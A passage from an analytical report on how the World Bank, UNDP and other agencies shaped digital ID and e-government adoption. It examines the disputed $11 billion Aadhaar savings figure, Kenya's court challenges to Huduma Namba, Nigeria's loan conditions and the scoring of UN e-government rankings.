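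CGD also commissioned the study, as part of an assessment of its own influence, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, helped pay for it. Soskis worked at the Urban Institute, a separate research organisation, and interviewed 15 people, nearly all of whom had a stake in the field's importance. He acknowledges this problem and repeatedly says when he cannot attribute an effect. The dates and grants in his account are probably reliable, but the claim that CGD sped things up rests on the memories of people who worked with Gelb and liked him.

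Speed may not be the most important effect. Another group of officials had been working on identity for longer and had different priorities. The Inter-American Development Bank took up civil registration in 2002, after its staff saw that poor people in Latin America could not claim benefits because they could not prove who they were. Civil registration specialists, some of them in UN agencies, led the campaign for the 2015 legal identity target. In September 2014 several development banks and the South Korean government organised an identity conference in Seoul. It focused mostly on registering births and deaths, and CGD sent no one.

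Without Aadhaar and the Bank, the agencies might still have made identity a priority in the 2010s, but spent more of the money on registrars and birth certificates. Soskis does not draw this inference, but he reports that some civil registration specialists worried at the time that biometrics would divert investment from their work, because a government could now enrol undocumented adults without first repairing its birth register.

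In Somalia, the government had its own reason to want an ID system, and advisers broadened the project. President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud wanted Somalis to vote directly rather than through their clans, which required a voter roll. By Gelb's account, an organisation close to the president's office asked him to help with a proposal to the World Bank, and he edited the text and encouraged a more foundational system. At the end of 2016 the Bank, UNDP and the UN's migration agency began a joint assessment, and the Bank later agreed to support a foundational ID. Soskis thinks Somalia might well have won the Bank's support without Gelb, but that his help probably sped up the process and made sure the system would serve more than elections.

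### The 11 billion dollar claim

The World Bank's best-known statement about Aadhaar is that the Indian government could save more than US$11 billion a year because it was replacing many subsidies with payments tied to digital ID. The figure appeared in January 2016, in a short section on digital identity in *World Development Report 2016*, an edition of the Bank's main annual publication. Atick, Gelb and two others contributed to the section. On the same page, they called the evidence on the effects of digital ID "still largely anecdotal".

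The footnote cited CGAP's *From Cash to Digital Transfers in India* (2015). CGAP, the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor, is a partnership with its offices at the Bank. The brief estimates that India's main cash transfers to the poor, including pensions, scholarships, payments for rural public works and a cooking gas subsidy, are worth US$11.3 billion a year. That figure is the total the government paid out, so saving that much would have meant ending almost all the payments.

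Reetika Khera pointed out the discrepancy in July 2016, but ministers and officials kept using the figure, as the security researcher Anand Venkatanarayanan described in The Wire, an Indian news site, in 2017. The information technology minister repeated it in September 2016. In April 2017 the government cited it in an affidavit to the Supreme Court, in reply to a petition against rules that made Aadhaar compulsory for welfare. It attached the relevant page of the Bank's report but not the CGAP brief. The head of the identity authority used the figure in May, and the attorney general referred to the Bank's report twice in a separate case about whether the constitution protects privacy.

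Venkatanarayanan wrote to the Bank in July 2017 and got an explanation that did not involve the CGAP brief. The Bank said its figure came from two academic studies. One found that biometric smart cards had reduced leakage in a rural jobs scheme by 10.8 percentage points, and the other found that a change to the cooking gas subsidy had cut purchases of subsidised fuel by 11 to 14 per cent. The Bank had applied these rates to all of India's welfare programmes, which it put at $70 billion to $100 billion a year. The lowest rate on the smaller total gives about $7.6 billion, and the highest rate on the larger total gives $14 billion. The Bank rounded this range to $8 billion to $14 billion and reported the midpoint. It said the footnote was incomplete and gave no further details.

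The Bank then changed the footnote in the electronic version of the report but not the sentence. The critics had several objections to the new version, and most of them seem right.

- Drèze and Khera (2018), in *Aadhaar's $11-billion question*, asked the Bank what it had counted as welfare. The $100 billion total included half of all central government schemes, some of them for roads, dairy farming and wildlife, and the $70 billion total included fertiliser and petroleum subsidies. Applied only to the $11.3 billion of cash transfers, the Bank's own rates would give savings of roughly $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion.
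- The smart cards were not Aadhaar. The gas experiment did use it, but together with payments into bank accounts, which may have reduced fraud without any biometrics.
- The smart card study found no fall in government spending. More of the same money reached the workers. That is a real benefit, arguably a better one than a budget saving, but the Bank had written about savings in government expenditure.
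- The gas result was itself in dispute. The government told Parliament that its gas subsidy bill had also fallen because of lower oil prices and a campaign that encouraged people to give the subsidy up.

Drèze and Khera suspected that the Bank had chosen its definition of welfare afterwards to reproduce the $11 billion figure. Venkatanarayanan thought the simplest explanation was that someone had mistaken transfers for savings. The Bank's account could still be true, since two unrelated figures can both be close to $11 billion. But the Bank never published a calculation from before the report, and if its account is true, it would be an odd coincidence that the footnote cited the one document containing the figure $11.3 billion.

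Other estimates from the Bank and its circle were no more consistent. When the report came out, Oneindia's *Aadhaar ID saving Indian govt about $1 bln per annum* reported a Bank figure of about $1 billion a year. The CGAP brief attributed to the Bank a 2012 estimate of $20 billion. Staff writing on a World Bank blog guessed $100 billion, assuming that India spent $500 billion a year on welfare, which would have been more than a fifth of its GDP. This hundredfold range should have discouraged anyone from presenting one of the estimates to a court.

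Some people at the Bank had doubts about how India was using the figure. In emails from February 2018, which Scroll.in published from a Quartz report, a senior official who had worked on the 2016 report told Venkatanarayanan that $11 billion was a potential saving and depended on an accountable government. In India "many of the underlying conditions are not met", the official wrote, and he should ask the government why it left out the caveats. The official also said that the Bank was discussing a press release. Almost a year later it had issued none. In January 2019 the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, cited the Bank's estimate on his blog and said that the savings could pay for three programmes the size of India's national health insurance scheme, according to The Quint's *Why Did Jaitley Cite Debunked Claim of Aadhaar Saving $11 Billion?*

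The Bank's leaders were still enthusiastic in public. Its vice-president for Africa wrote in 2017 that Aadhaar had already saved enough to pay for itself within a few years. Paul Romer, then its chief economist, said the same year that India's system was the most sophisticated he had seen and that it could be good for the world if others adopted it. India's identity authority quotes him on its website.

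The official was right that the 2016 report as a whole was cautious. It mainly argued that digital technology had delivered less than people hoped, and the new footnote ended with a warning about accountable institutions. The Indian government bears most of the blame for dropping the caveats. But by mid-2017 the Bank knew that the government was using the Bank's number in litigation over people's access to food and pensions, and a one-page correction would have taken very little effort.

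Endorsement did not cause India to build Aadhaar, but it helped the government defend making Aadhaar compulsory, though how much is unclear. The Supreme Court ruled against the government on privacy in 2017, although one judge accepted that directing welfare to the right people was a valid reason to collect data. In 2018 the court struck down the use of Aadhaar by private companies. Nobody has shown that the $11 billion savings figure affected either ruling. The figure remained in use after it was refuted, and RUPE's *Spurious Claims of Giant Fiscal Savings; Grim Realities*, a critical Indian account, calls the claim of giant savings a "zombie statistic".

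### Governments as exporters

India itself now promotes its systems abroad. *Africa Looks to India as Digital Governance Partnerships Expand* (Kassouwi, 2026) reports that by February 2026 India had signed agreements on digital public infrastructure with 23 countries, six of them African, which gave their governments access to 18 Indian platforms. By July there were 24 countries, as IANS's *India strengthens global digital cooperation through DPI partnerships with 24 countries* (2026) reported from Parliament.

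Despite their number, these agreements are fairly weak evidence that Aadhaar is spreading. They provide for training, feasibility studies and pilots. The two projects furthest along, in Kenya and Cuba, involve DigiLocker, an online store for official documents. Several other governments are discussing Indian software for telemedicine, hospitals and office work. None of the projects the minister named is a copy of Aadhaar. Its clearest descendant abroad is still MOSIP, the free platform from Bangalore.

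India also has reasons to promote its identity and payment systems that have little to do with development. *From physical infrastructure to digital rails* (Singal, 2026) treats Sri Lanka's digital ID project as a case of India exporting these systems to build regional influence. India would still have this motive if an agency declined to support such a project.

The agencies remain involved, often as organisers. UNDP arranged a two-week study mission to India, from late August to early September 2026, for officials from Ethiopia, Malawi, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Zambia and representatives of the African Union (UNDP, 2026). They met the Aadhaar authority, the national payments company and several ministries. IANS's *India, UN agencies review e-KYC and Digital Identity Project in Malawi* (2026) reports that a fund India set up with the UN pays for a digital identity project in Malawi that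 UN agencies help to run. MSC's *A visit to India by Indonesian delegates for a learning exchange* (2026) describes a March 2025 visit in which the Gates Foundation was a partner. Indonesia had issued compulsory biometric cards since 2011, so the visit could have influenced how it used ID in payments but not whether it had a biometric ID.

When UNDP launched the programme behind the African mission in June, its Africa director, Ahunna Eziakonwa, said that the biggest barrier to digital public infrastructure on the continent was a lack of finance and of projects ready for investment, "not political will" (UNDP, 2026). If she is right, African governments already want these systems, and the agencies affect how soon they get them. She was promoting a programme that helps to raise money, so she had some reason to see the problem that way.

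Agencies still use large numbers in their promotion. At the end of the mission, another UNDP director, Jide Okeke, said that digital public infrastructure could raise GDP in emerging economies by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. An economy that grows by 4 per cent a year takes about five years to grow by 20 per cent, so growth would have to roughly double, starting immediately. Okeke may have meant the far smaller claim that growth would be 20 to 30 per cent faster, for example 5 per cent a year instead of 4. A minister who quotes the first version to a parliament will be in much the same position as Jaitley.

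Countries that learned about digital ID from others have begun to sell their own expertise. In August 2026 Ethiopia turned its national ID programme into a state enterprise, FaydaVerse, which aims to export its expertise across Africa (Burt, 2026, *Faydaverse officially enters Africa's DPI market*). The programme has recorded nearly 50 million registrations and more than 160 million identity checks so far, according to a state news agency story republished by allAfrica (*Faydaverse Ushers in New Era of Ethiopia's Digital Sovereignty and Inclusive Growth*, 2026). Ethiopian officials were in India on the UNDP mission within weeks of the launch, so the country was still learning from others at about the time it began offering its own expertise. Macdonald (2026), in *Public sector joins digital identity export market as countries package DPI capacity*, also counts Pakistan as an exporter and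 describes the business as a new public-sector industry, though East African governments were already asking for Pakistan's help by 2020.

This trade makes a pause by the agencies less effective than it would have been in 2014. At that time, a government that the World Bank turned down could go to a commercial vendor or build the system itself. Now it can also ask India, Pakistan or Ethiopia, and a state enterprise that wants customers has little reason to tell them whom its system failed to reach. But the World Bank has helped fund Ethiopia's ID, so it helped pay for some of the expertise that FaydaVerse plans to export.

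## Kenya and Nigeria: adoption with and without a large outside loan

Kenya and Nigeria are a better test than India of whether governments needed outside help to build a national ID. Both were trying to link their identity registers by the mid-2000s, and both took the World Bank's advice in the 2010s. In 2020 Nigeria agreed to borrow from the Bank and two European lenders to expand its system. Kenya passed its law and enrolled its people without a loan for the system itself, although the Bank lent the government money partly for passing the law.

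### What outsiders did in Kenya before 2018

Kenya started merging its registers of persons in 2005, four years before India committed to Aadhaar. The Bank became involved later, through welfare programmes, and the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, traced its role through project documents. From 2013 the Bank supported a safety net programme that brought together five cash transfers, including those for orphans, older people and people with severe disabilities. The Bank recommended electronic payments with a two-step identity check and a single register of beneficiaries that officials could check against civil registration data. A separate US$126 million loan for the orphans' programme included biometric enrolment of recipients. Part of a US$250 million credit in 2018 went towards extending the register to households that might qualify in future.

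The researchers conclude that these conditional loans eventually led to Kenya's national ID system. That seems too strong, because a register of welfare recipients covers a small part of the population, and the national system was also meant to support passports, driving licences and work permits, which have nothing to do with cash transfers. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the World Bank had reason, as a lender, to want better identification in Kenya. It wanted its money to reach real people and to reach each of them once. *Identification Systems Analysis* (2016), the Bank's assessment of Kenya's ID systems, explains that the Bank supported transfer programmes that "place particular demands on identification systems".

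Kenya's fingerprint system could check whether a document was valid, but other agencies could not use it to check that the person holding the document was its owner. Separate programmes were therefore building their own biometric systems, and the electoral commission had one too. The Bank's assessment suggested a central database, like Aadhaar, that would return a yes or no when a bank or a border post checked whether a person was who they claimed to be. It also recommended a unique number from birth, and a trip to India and Pakistan for the officials who issued IDs and those who relied on them.

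### The 2018 law and the credit that rewarded it

On 20 November 2018 Kenya's National Assembly passed an omnibus bill. One of its provisions put into law the National Integrated Identity Management System, which an executive order had set up earlier that year. The High Court of Kenya quoted the new section in full in *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020). The system would be the single source of personal information on every citizen and registered foreigner. It would give each a number, pull in data from other government registers, and support the printing of nearly every official document, including student cards. The law's definition of "biometric" covered fingerprints, hand and earlobe shape, retina and iris patterns, voice and DNA. The law also provided for collecting the GPS coordinates of people's homes.

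The law took effect on 18 January 2019. In March the government began a mass registration that was supposed to take 30 days. Kenyans came to know the number as Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number".

Two months later the World Bank's board approved a US$750 million policy credit to Kenya. The Bank's *Kenya Inclusive Growth and Fiscal Management Development Policy Financing* (2019) lists nine prior actions, including measures on housing, fertiliser, fuel tax and the coast guard. The ninth combined a broadband strategy with the amendment that created the ID system. Bank staff expected a biometric ID to help direct farm subsidies, welfare and online medical services to the right people.

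The Centre for Internet and Society writes that the financing agreement "mandated" Kenya to pass the amendment. That is slightly misleading, because Kenya had passed it six months before the Bank's board approved the credit. The Bank rewarded a step Kenya had already taken, much as it did with the PhilSys pilot in the Philippines.

The government could have passed the law with the credit in mind, since the Bank discussed the operation with other donors as early as February 2018, nine months before the vote. I think the credit is unlikely to have mattered much, because the law was only half of one of the nine items the Bank was paying for, and the Bank would probably have lent the money without it. The government could also spend the credit on anything, including the registration, so it is not quite right to say that Kenya had no outside money for the system.

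More importantly, none of the nine actions required a data protection law, though the programme document notes that a draft bill was "in preparation". The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members have long struggled to get Kenyan identity papers, challenged the ID law in a petition dated 14 February 2019, three weeks before the Bank's first formal review of the credit. The Bank therefore approved a payment for the law while Kenyan judges were considering whether it was constitutional, and before Kenya had a data protection statute.

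The Bank's economists, who prepared the credit, may have seen the ID amendment as a minor item, and their follow-up suggests they did. The World Bank's *Kenya Inclusive Growth and Fiscal Management Development Policy Operation* (2022) reviews this credit and a larger one that followed, US$1.75 billion in all. It rates the programme satisfactory but acknowledges that no indicator measured the effect of giving everyone a digital number. Eleven months after a court quashed the rollout of the ID cards, the Bank counted the objective that included the ID law as achieved, judging it by the growth of bank lending and by new investment projects.

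### How the courts stopped Huduma Namba

Three organisations brought the 2019 case: the Nubian Rights Forum, the Kenya Human Rights Commission (a campaign group) and the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights (a state body). The forum argued that registration officers already demanded extra proof of nationality from Nubians, and that people who could not get the old documents would also lose health care, fertiliser and cash transfers if these came to require the new number. It also objected that the Senate had never debated the bill, and that an omnibus bill is meant for small, uncontroversial corrections.

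Its main technical witness was Anand Venkatanarayanan, the Indian researcher who had challenged the Bank's $11 billion figure. He told the court that the Kenyan system was similar to Aadhaar in function and architecture and would carry the same risks. He added that ageing makes it harder to choose a match threshold, because a strict one lets a person enrol again years later and a loose one turns away some new applicants as duplicates. He cited a study that estimated about 10 million people would be wrongly turned away in a population the size of India's.

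Parliament passed the Data Protection Act after the main hearings had ended but before the judges ruled on 30 January 2020. The court struck out the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates as intrusive and unnecessary. It accepted that the system could exclude people and discriminate against them, but did not think this was enough to make it unconstitutional. The government could go ahead once it had an "appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework", as the Centre for Internet and Society quotes the ruling.

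The government issued regulations and, on 18 November 2020, announced the rollout of the cards. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional research and litigation group, and the law professor Yash Pal Ghai went back to court, arguing that section 31 of the new act required a data protection impact assessment first. Such an assessment is a written study that describes the planned data processing, tests whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people's rights and measures to reduce them.

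The High Court of Kenya agreed with the institute in *Republic v Mucheru* (2021). The state had collected the data in March 2019, eight months before the act came into force, and courts normally presume that a law does not apply retroactively. Judge Jairus Ngaah held that this act did, reasoning that the constitution already protected privacy when the registration took place, so the act only supplied the means of enforcing a duty the state already had. In his view the state had chosen "to put the cart before the horse" and had to live with the result. He quashed the rollout and ordered an impact assessment before any more processing, but did not order the government to delete the data.

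Kenya's Data Commissioner, who is responsible for enforcing the act, opposed the case, in effect arguing for letting the rollout stand. She said that the applicants should have complained to her office first, and that the act did not apply to data from before it came into force. The judge accepted the first objection against Ghai but not against the institute, a private organisation, and stopped the rollout.

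The judge also noted that a separate High Court bench had nullified the 2018 amending act because the National Assembly had passed it without the Senate. The government had appealed, and he was not sure where the appeal stood. The Bank had accepted this act as a completed reform "enacted, through its Parliament".

In 2022 the government asked the Court of Appeal to let it keep issuing cards in the meantime. The judges refused because the government was already complying with the order and had applied too late, according to The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*. Public interest in the cards was already modest, as only 300,000 of the 2.2 million people who had registered for one responded to text messages about it.

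### Maisha Namba

William Ruto became president in September 2022, and his government replaced Huduma Namba with a new scheme, Maisha Namba. It has four parts: a unique personal number, a chip card, a digital version of the ID, and a National Master Population Register. Apart from the name, the main change was that people would get their number when their birth was registered. The Bank had recommended in 2016 that numbers be assigned from birth. The idea may have survived a change of government because of the Bank's advice, or because any official trying to stop duplicate identities would eventually think of it.

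UNDP's role began on 14 August 2023, when it signed a memorandum of understanding with Kenya's government. It promised technical assistance and help raising money, according to The Star's *Kenya, UNDP ink deal for personal digital identity rollout* (2023). Julius Bitok, the senior official in charge, said Kenya hoped to use the UN's experience of supporting at least 25 countries. Kenya News Agency's *Kenya, UNDP partner for Digital ID development* lists the personal number and the smart card among the partnership's aims. The Gates Foundation has also given advice. By August 2024 nobody had announced an outside lender for the scheme.

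In December 2023 the High Court halted Maisha Namba because the government had not done a data protection impact assessment. The Katiba Institute was again among the groups that sued. The University of Copenhagen's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*, a reposted news report, describes the ruling as a repeat of the decision that began the collapse of Huduma Namba. Judges lifted the suspension early in 2024, imposed another in July and lifted that one in August.

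This episode weakens the argument that agencies' advice makes adoption safer. The government must have known that an impact assessment was required, since a court had quashed its predecessor's rollout two years before for lacking one. UNDP had been a formal partner for about four months by the time of the later ruling, which may have been too short to change much, and a memorandum gives an adviser no power to insist. But an adviser with experience of 25 countries would be expected to raise the need for an impact assessment first.

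### Nigeria had a system before it had a loan

Nigeria's first national ID scheme began in 1978 and collapsed within 18 months. In the second, which began in 2001, a private contractor, Sagem, enrolled 52.6 million of a planned 60 million people and issued 37.3 million cards before the government shelved the project in 2006 amid allegations of impropriety over the contract. The project, which Nigeria had started without the World Bank, had cost about US$236.8 million.

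In 2006, before India started Aadhaar, a government committee proposed a new national identity database linked to other agencies' registers. People would carry a chip card that worked for several services, and the agencies would keep the fingerprints they had collected. The committee's lawyers wanted all security agencies to have access to the information on the cards, and suggested collecting more biometrics, including genome sequences.

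According to the Centre for Internet and Society, the Bank's 2015 diagnostic advised Nigeria to expand quickly and give everyone a unique official identity within three to five years. Nigeria was reportedly the first country to send a team to India under the Bank's auspices to study Aadhaar. ID4D then funded a roadmap, which Nigeria's federal cabinet endorsed.

The loan, called Digital Identification for Development, followed in 2020. The Bank's arm for the poorest countries agreed to lend US$115 million, the French development agency US$100 million and the European Investment Bank US$215 million, or US$430 million in total. The money was to help the National Identity Management Commission raise the number of people with a national identification number to about 150 million in three years.

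To justify the cost, the Bank's appraisal used a calculation similar to the one for India. Nigeria's 2018 budget included US$5.8 billion for government salaries and US$970 million for pensions. If the ID cut that spending by 5 per cent by removing nonexistent or ineligible recipients, it would save about US$340 million a year. The arithmetic is right, and the total is better chosen than the Indian one, because payrolls and pensions can include people who are paid twice or who have died. But the 5 per cent is an assumption. At that rate the project would pay for itself in about 15 months, and at 1 per cent it would take more than six years.

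### The conditions on the Nigerian money

Unlike the Kenyan credit, Nigeria's financing agreement set legal conditions for releasing the money. According to the Centre for Internet and Society, Nigeria could not withdraw the funds until it had enacted a suitable data protection law and amended the act that governs the identity commission. The amendments had to limit the commission's power to share personal data, widen the group of people who could get a number, make registration easier, and let people prove their identity in other ways. The agreement also required Nigeria to follow ID4D's principles, and the Bank advised against denying anyone a service for lack of a number until most of the population had one.

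These are serious conditions, and the privacy law had to be in place before the Bank paid. Only a year earlier, the Bank had paid Kenya with no such requirement. The most likely explanation is that identity was the whole purpose of the Nigerian project, so identification specialists wrote the terms, whereas in Kenya identity was one item in a budget operation.

Nigeria enacted its data protection law in June 2023, about three years after the loan agreement. The loan condition may have helped, since the government had US$430 million to gain. But three years is rather slow for a government that badly wanted the money, and the Bank had hoped to reach 150 million people in about that time. Nigerian campaigners and the growing number of African countries with such laws also added pressure. Nobody has shown how much the condition contributed. It probably affected the law's content and timing to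 some degree without being the only reason for the law.

The advice not to make the number compulsory had less effect. In 2020, the year of the loan, Nigeria updated the 2006 committee's report to recommend that every government department require the number and that phone companies link it to each SIM card. The Indian researchers attribute this to security concerns after the United States refused visas to Nigerians, citing inadequate information and fears of terrorism. They report that Nigerians now need the number for several key services. The Bank could use the loan to make the law allow alternatives, but it had too little leverage to stop a government worried about terrorism and its standing in Washington from requiring the number.

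The Bank's aims also conflicted somewhat with its advice. The project documents describe making the ID system "indispensable" to a digital economy, and using bank accounts, SIM cards, health care and school admission to encourage people to register. A government reading them could reasonably conclude that the Bank objected to compulsion mainly because it was too early.

### How much of this came from Aadhaar?

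The Centre for Internet and Society compared the Kenyan and Nigerian systems with Aadhaar and found them strikingly similar. Like Aadhaar, Kenya's system has a central database, a unique number and a mandate to authenticate people for other agencies. Kenya's amendment added iris scans after the Bank described India's use of them as successful. It also dropped the requirement to state one's ethnicity, which India's Aadhaar Act forbids collecting.

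The researchers acknowledge that they could not get many of the contracts and agreements, and they write that in some cases "there is no direct correlation, but important inferences can be drawn". The Kenyan half of the comparison relies heavily on such inferences, and several of them are weak. Kenya dropped ethnicity because politicians had used it to mobilise voters, which explains the decision without any influence from Aadhaar. The Bank had told Kenya to weigh the costs and benefits of iris scans before introducing them, but Kenya's law went on to authorise DNA, voice and earlobe data, none of which Aadhaar collects. The Kenyan regulations also made the new number the primary proof of identity for every government agency, which goes further than Indian law. Kenya could not have copied either provision from Aadhaar, and the wish to collect so much data seems to have come from Kenya itself.

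The evidence is better for Nigeria, because the design changed and the documents give the reason. The 2006 committee had wanted a chip card. The 2020 project preferred a basic credential, because cards and enrolment staff are the most expensive parts of an ID system. Transactions that need more certainty would use biometric checks against the central register. The project also adopted India's method of enrolment, in which public and private organisations register people and earn a fee for each new number. The Bank noted that India had enrolled more than a billion people this way in under five years. The researchers object that the Bank left out the fraud, which led India to blacklist more than 50,000 operators. The omission matters, especially for a country whose previous ID scheme had ended in a contracting scandal, though paying only for numbers that survive deduplication removes one kind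 of cheating.

The Kenyan petitioners also cited India's experience with Aadhaar throughout their case. An Indian expert testified for them, a researcher from Privacy International in London swore an affidavit, and the Open Society Justice Initiative, part of George Soros's foundation network, gave legal support. Foreign advice had at least as much effect in Kenya's courts as in its ministries.

### Money, example and domestic politics

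Neither government needed a loan to decide that it wanted a national ID. Kenya passed legislation and enrolled people without a loan, and Nigeria had done the same twice before the Bank's project. This supports the view that governments led adoption, but it may not apply to poorer countries. Kenya is middle-income and Nigeria exports oil. A government with a much smaller budget, such as Somalia's, could hardly have spent US$236.8 million on a failed attempt and then started again.

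The loan seems to have mattered more for the terms of adoption than for the decision to adopt. In Nigeria it came with a cheaper design, a faster timetable and demands for legal protections, which the government met more readily than the demand about compulsion. The researchers add that the World Bank's influence ends when its financing does, but the system remains.

In Kenya, domestic institutions provided the safeguards that loan conditions were supposed to provide in Nigeria. Judges removed DNA and GPS data from the scheme and twice stopped a rollout because there was no impact assessment. They acted later than a loan condition would have, because they could act only after the state had collected the data, but they could bind an unwilling government. This depended on a constitutional right to privacy, courts willing to enforce it, and organisations able to sue. Many countries that take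 the agencies' advice lack at least one of these. Even in Kenya, the courts delayed the project and changed parts of it, and a second government then built much the same thing.

The two cases also suggest that a pause in the Bank's support would have had different effects in each country. If the Bank had refused to support Nigeria in 2020, the government would still have had its ID number and its SIM card rule, but it would have lost a reason to pass a data protection law. Kenya would probably have had the same law and court cases even if the Bank had struck the ID amendment from Kenya's list in 2019, and the Bank would have given up almost nothing.

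## E-government: loans, rankings and systems that were little used

Nigerians need their identification number for several key services, so they use the ID system whether or not they like it. Most e-government is optional. When a ministry puts an application form online, people who distrust the website or cannot reach it can usually still apply at the office. Agencies have promoted e-government for more than two decades, with much the same tools as digital ID, and its record shows what their support achieves when people can choose not to use a system.

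### Loans, country programmes and two indexes

Development banks pay for e-government mainly through project loans. In early 2024, the World Bank had 24 active digital projects in sub-Saharan Africa worth US$2.8 billion, according to Biometric Update's *UNDP, World Bank take stock of digital transformation progress*, though the Bank's digital lending also covers internet access. In Nepal, the World Bank's *Digital Nepal Acceleration (DNA) Project* (2022) proposed a credit of US$140 million. In early 2026, the Bank approved another US$50 million and the Asian Development Bank US$40 million for a project that includes data hosting and cybersecurity, according to The Kathmandu Post's *ADB approves $40 million concessional loan to boost Nepal’s digital transformation* (2026).

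Loans of this kind suit bridges better than software, since a portal that nobody maintains soon fills up with broken links and old forms. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Co-Develop, a fund for digital public infrastructure, argue that the banks still finance digital systems as one-off products for single ministries. Participants at a roundtable they organised urged the banks to pay for running costs as well, according to Biometric Update's *Brookings and Co-Develop urge smarter MDB financing and digital infrastructure reuse*.

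UNDP often runs its country projects with another donor's money. In Serbia it ran a digital government programme from 2017 to 2022, and Britain funded three of the programme's five parts, according to UNDP. Across all countries, UNDP budgeted US$3.97 billion for 578 digital projects between 2014 and 2022 and spent almost US$3 billion of it.

Indexes cost much less than loans. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) has published its E-Government Survey since 2001, now every two years, and the World Bank publishes a GovTech Maturity Index, but neither comes with funding for the countries it covers.

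### How a country climbs the UN ranking

The UN score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = (online services + telecommunications + human capital) / 3

UN DESA's *E-Government Survey 2024 Technical Appendix* (2024) explains each part. The telecommunications number covers internet users, mobile subscriptions and the price of a connection. The human capital number is based mostly on schooling and adult literacy. For online services, two volunteers who know one of each country's official languages separately check its government websites for 183 features. Most features earn 1 if the volunteers find them and 0 if they don't. A transaction can earn 2 if a person can complete it, pay and receive the document online. UN DESA then standardises the results so that each part has a similar influence on the average, and rescales them so that the best country gets 1 and the worst 0.

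Two thirds of the score therefore depends mostly on phones and schools, which can produce odd neighbours in the 2024 ranking:

| Country | Rank | Overall | Online services | Telecommunications | Human capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 116 | 0.5956 | 0.3320 | 0.8129 | 0.6418 |
| Rwanda | 118 | 0.5799 | 0.8207 | 0.3724 | 0.5467 |
| Libya | 125 | 0.5466 | 0.0808 | 0.9639 | 0.5951 |
| Nigeria | 144 | 0.4815 | 0.5372 | 0.4836 | 0.4236 |

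Rwanda had one of Africa's highest scores for online services but ranked below Algeria. Libya had almost no online services but ranked only seven places below Rwanda. South Korea rose from fourth to first in the 2026 U.N. survey despite a weaker online services score, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Leads 2026 U.N. E-Government Survey After 12-Year Gap* (2026).

Websites are still the part a minister can change fastest. Suppose Nigeria had launched a portal before the 2024 survey that raised its online services score by 0.12, to 0.6572. If the score simply followed the share of features present, the portal would have needed to add about 22 of the 183 features, though standardisation makes the true number somewhat different. Nigeria's overall score would have risen by a third of 0.12, to 0.5215, moving it from the UN's "middle" group to its "high" group, which starts at 0.5. It would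 also have gained at least nine places, passing Senegal, which ranked 135th with 0.5162.

A portal can earn points in UN DESA's e-government ranking even if nobody uses it. The method does not include web analytics, so a form that ten people complete each year earns the same points as one that a million complete. Some features count twice because in 2024 UN DESA added "e-government literacy" to its measure of human capital. It assesses this literacy by checking government portals for features such as a search function, a privacy policy and live chat, so a ministry can raise its country's literacy score by adding live chat to its portal.

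The ranking is not easy to fake, though. The volunteers look for each feature as an ordinary user would, reviewers check their answers, and a feature that users cannot reach scores nothing. A portal therefore has to work, even if nobody visits it. The world average also rose from 0.6382 to 0.6675 between 2024 and 2026, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026), so most of Nigeria's hypothetical gain would only have kept it level with the average.

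The World Bank's *GovTech Maturity Index 2025* (2025) is not an independent check on the UN score, because five of its 48 indicators come from other organisations, and these include all three parts of the UN score. It also gives points for having a service portal, so a single portal can raise a country's score in both indexes, and several times within each. Officials in 158 economies filled in the Bank's questionnaire, and Bank staff then checked their evidence. Digital ID also counts in both indexes. The UN looks for it on portals, and the Bank added a question in 2025 about its use in online services.

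The Bank says that its index is not a ranking, but governments treat it as one. Bahrain announced that it had come 15th in the world (iGA, *World Bank Group’s 2025 GovTech Maturity Index (GTMI) ranks Bahrain second regionally*, 2025), and Australia's digital agency announced fifth place (DTA, 2025). Pakistan's state broadcaster reported a 17-place rise in the UN index (Radio Pakistan, *Pakistan climbs 17 places to rank 119th in UN E-Government Development Index*, 2026). These announcements show that governments value the scores, but not that any government built a portal to improve one.

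### Isomorphic mimicry

In *Building State Capability* (2017) and earlier papers, the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock suggest that governments might build things that do little because of "isomorphic mimicry", which means copying the outward form of a working institution without its function. "Isomorphic" comes from the sociology of organisations, where it describes how organisations in the same field come to look alike. "Mimicry" comes from biology, where a harmless species can gain protection by looking like a dangerous one.

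They argue that outsiders can easily see whether a government has a modern law, agency or computer system, but have trouble seeing whether it works. Donors therefore tend to reward governments for having these things. Officials who adopt them get money and approval at little risk, while officials who try something unfamiliar that might suit local conditions better get neither. A government can go on like this for decades, appearing to make progress with each reform while its ability to do its work hardly changes. The three call this a capability trap. They add that donors can make it worse by giving a new institution more work than it can handle, so that it fails and the next reform starts again from nothing.

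The imitation that political scientists describe in research on policy diffusion explains why a government copies a portal. Mimicry also explains why the portal can stay empty without anyone losing money or credit.

The best objection is that laws and systems often have to exist before they can be useful, and those that have little effect at first may matter later. Kenya's Data Protection Act could easily have had no practical effect, but a court used it to stop Huduma Namba. Rwanda's Irembo, the portal where people apply for government services, had processed more than 30 million requests by 2025, according to UNDP's *Digital Public Infrastructure in Africa*. That is roughly two requests for every Rwandan.

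In both cases, someone outside the ministry wanted the new form to work. Campaigners took the Kenyan act to court, and Irembo is a public-private partnership whose private partner presumably gains when people use it. The objection that a form can acquire a function therefore seems right, but this probably depends on somebody having a reason to make it happen. To tell a slow start from mimicry, a lender would need several years of data showing whether use was growing.

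### How often projects failed

The best-known failure rates come from Richard Heeks, who studies technology and development at the University of Manchester. In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003), he estimated that 35 per cent of projects in developing and transitional countries were total failures, 50 per cent partial failures and 15 per cent successes. Total failures were systems that governments never introduced or abandoned at once. Partial failures missed major goals or had significant unwanted effects. Successes gave most of the groups involved what they had wanted.

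The figures are less reliable than their fame suggests. Heeks offered them as estimates, based on case reports and earlier surveys that were not a random sample of projects. People may write up dramatic failures more often than dull ones, or they may hide their failures, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The middle category is also very broad, since most ambitious projects miss at least one major goal, and the estimates predate the smartphone.

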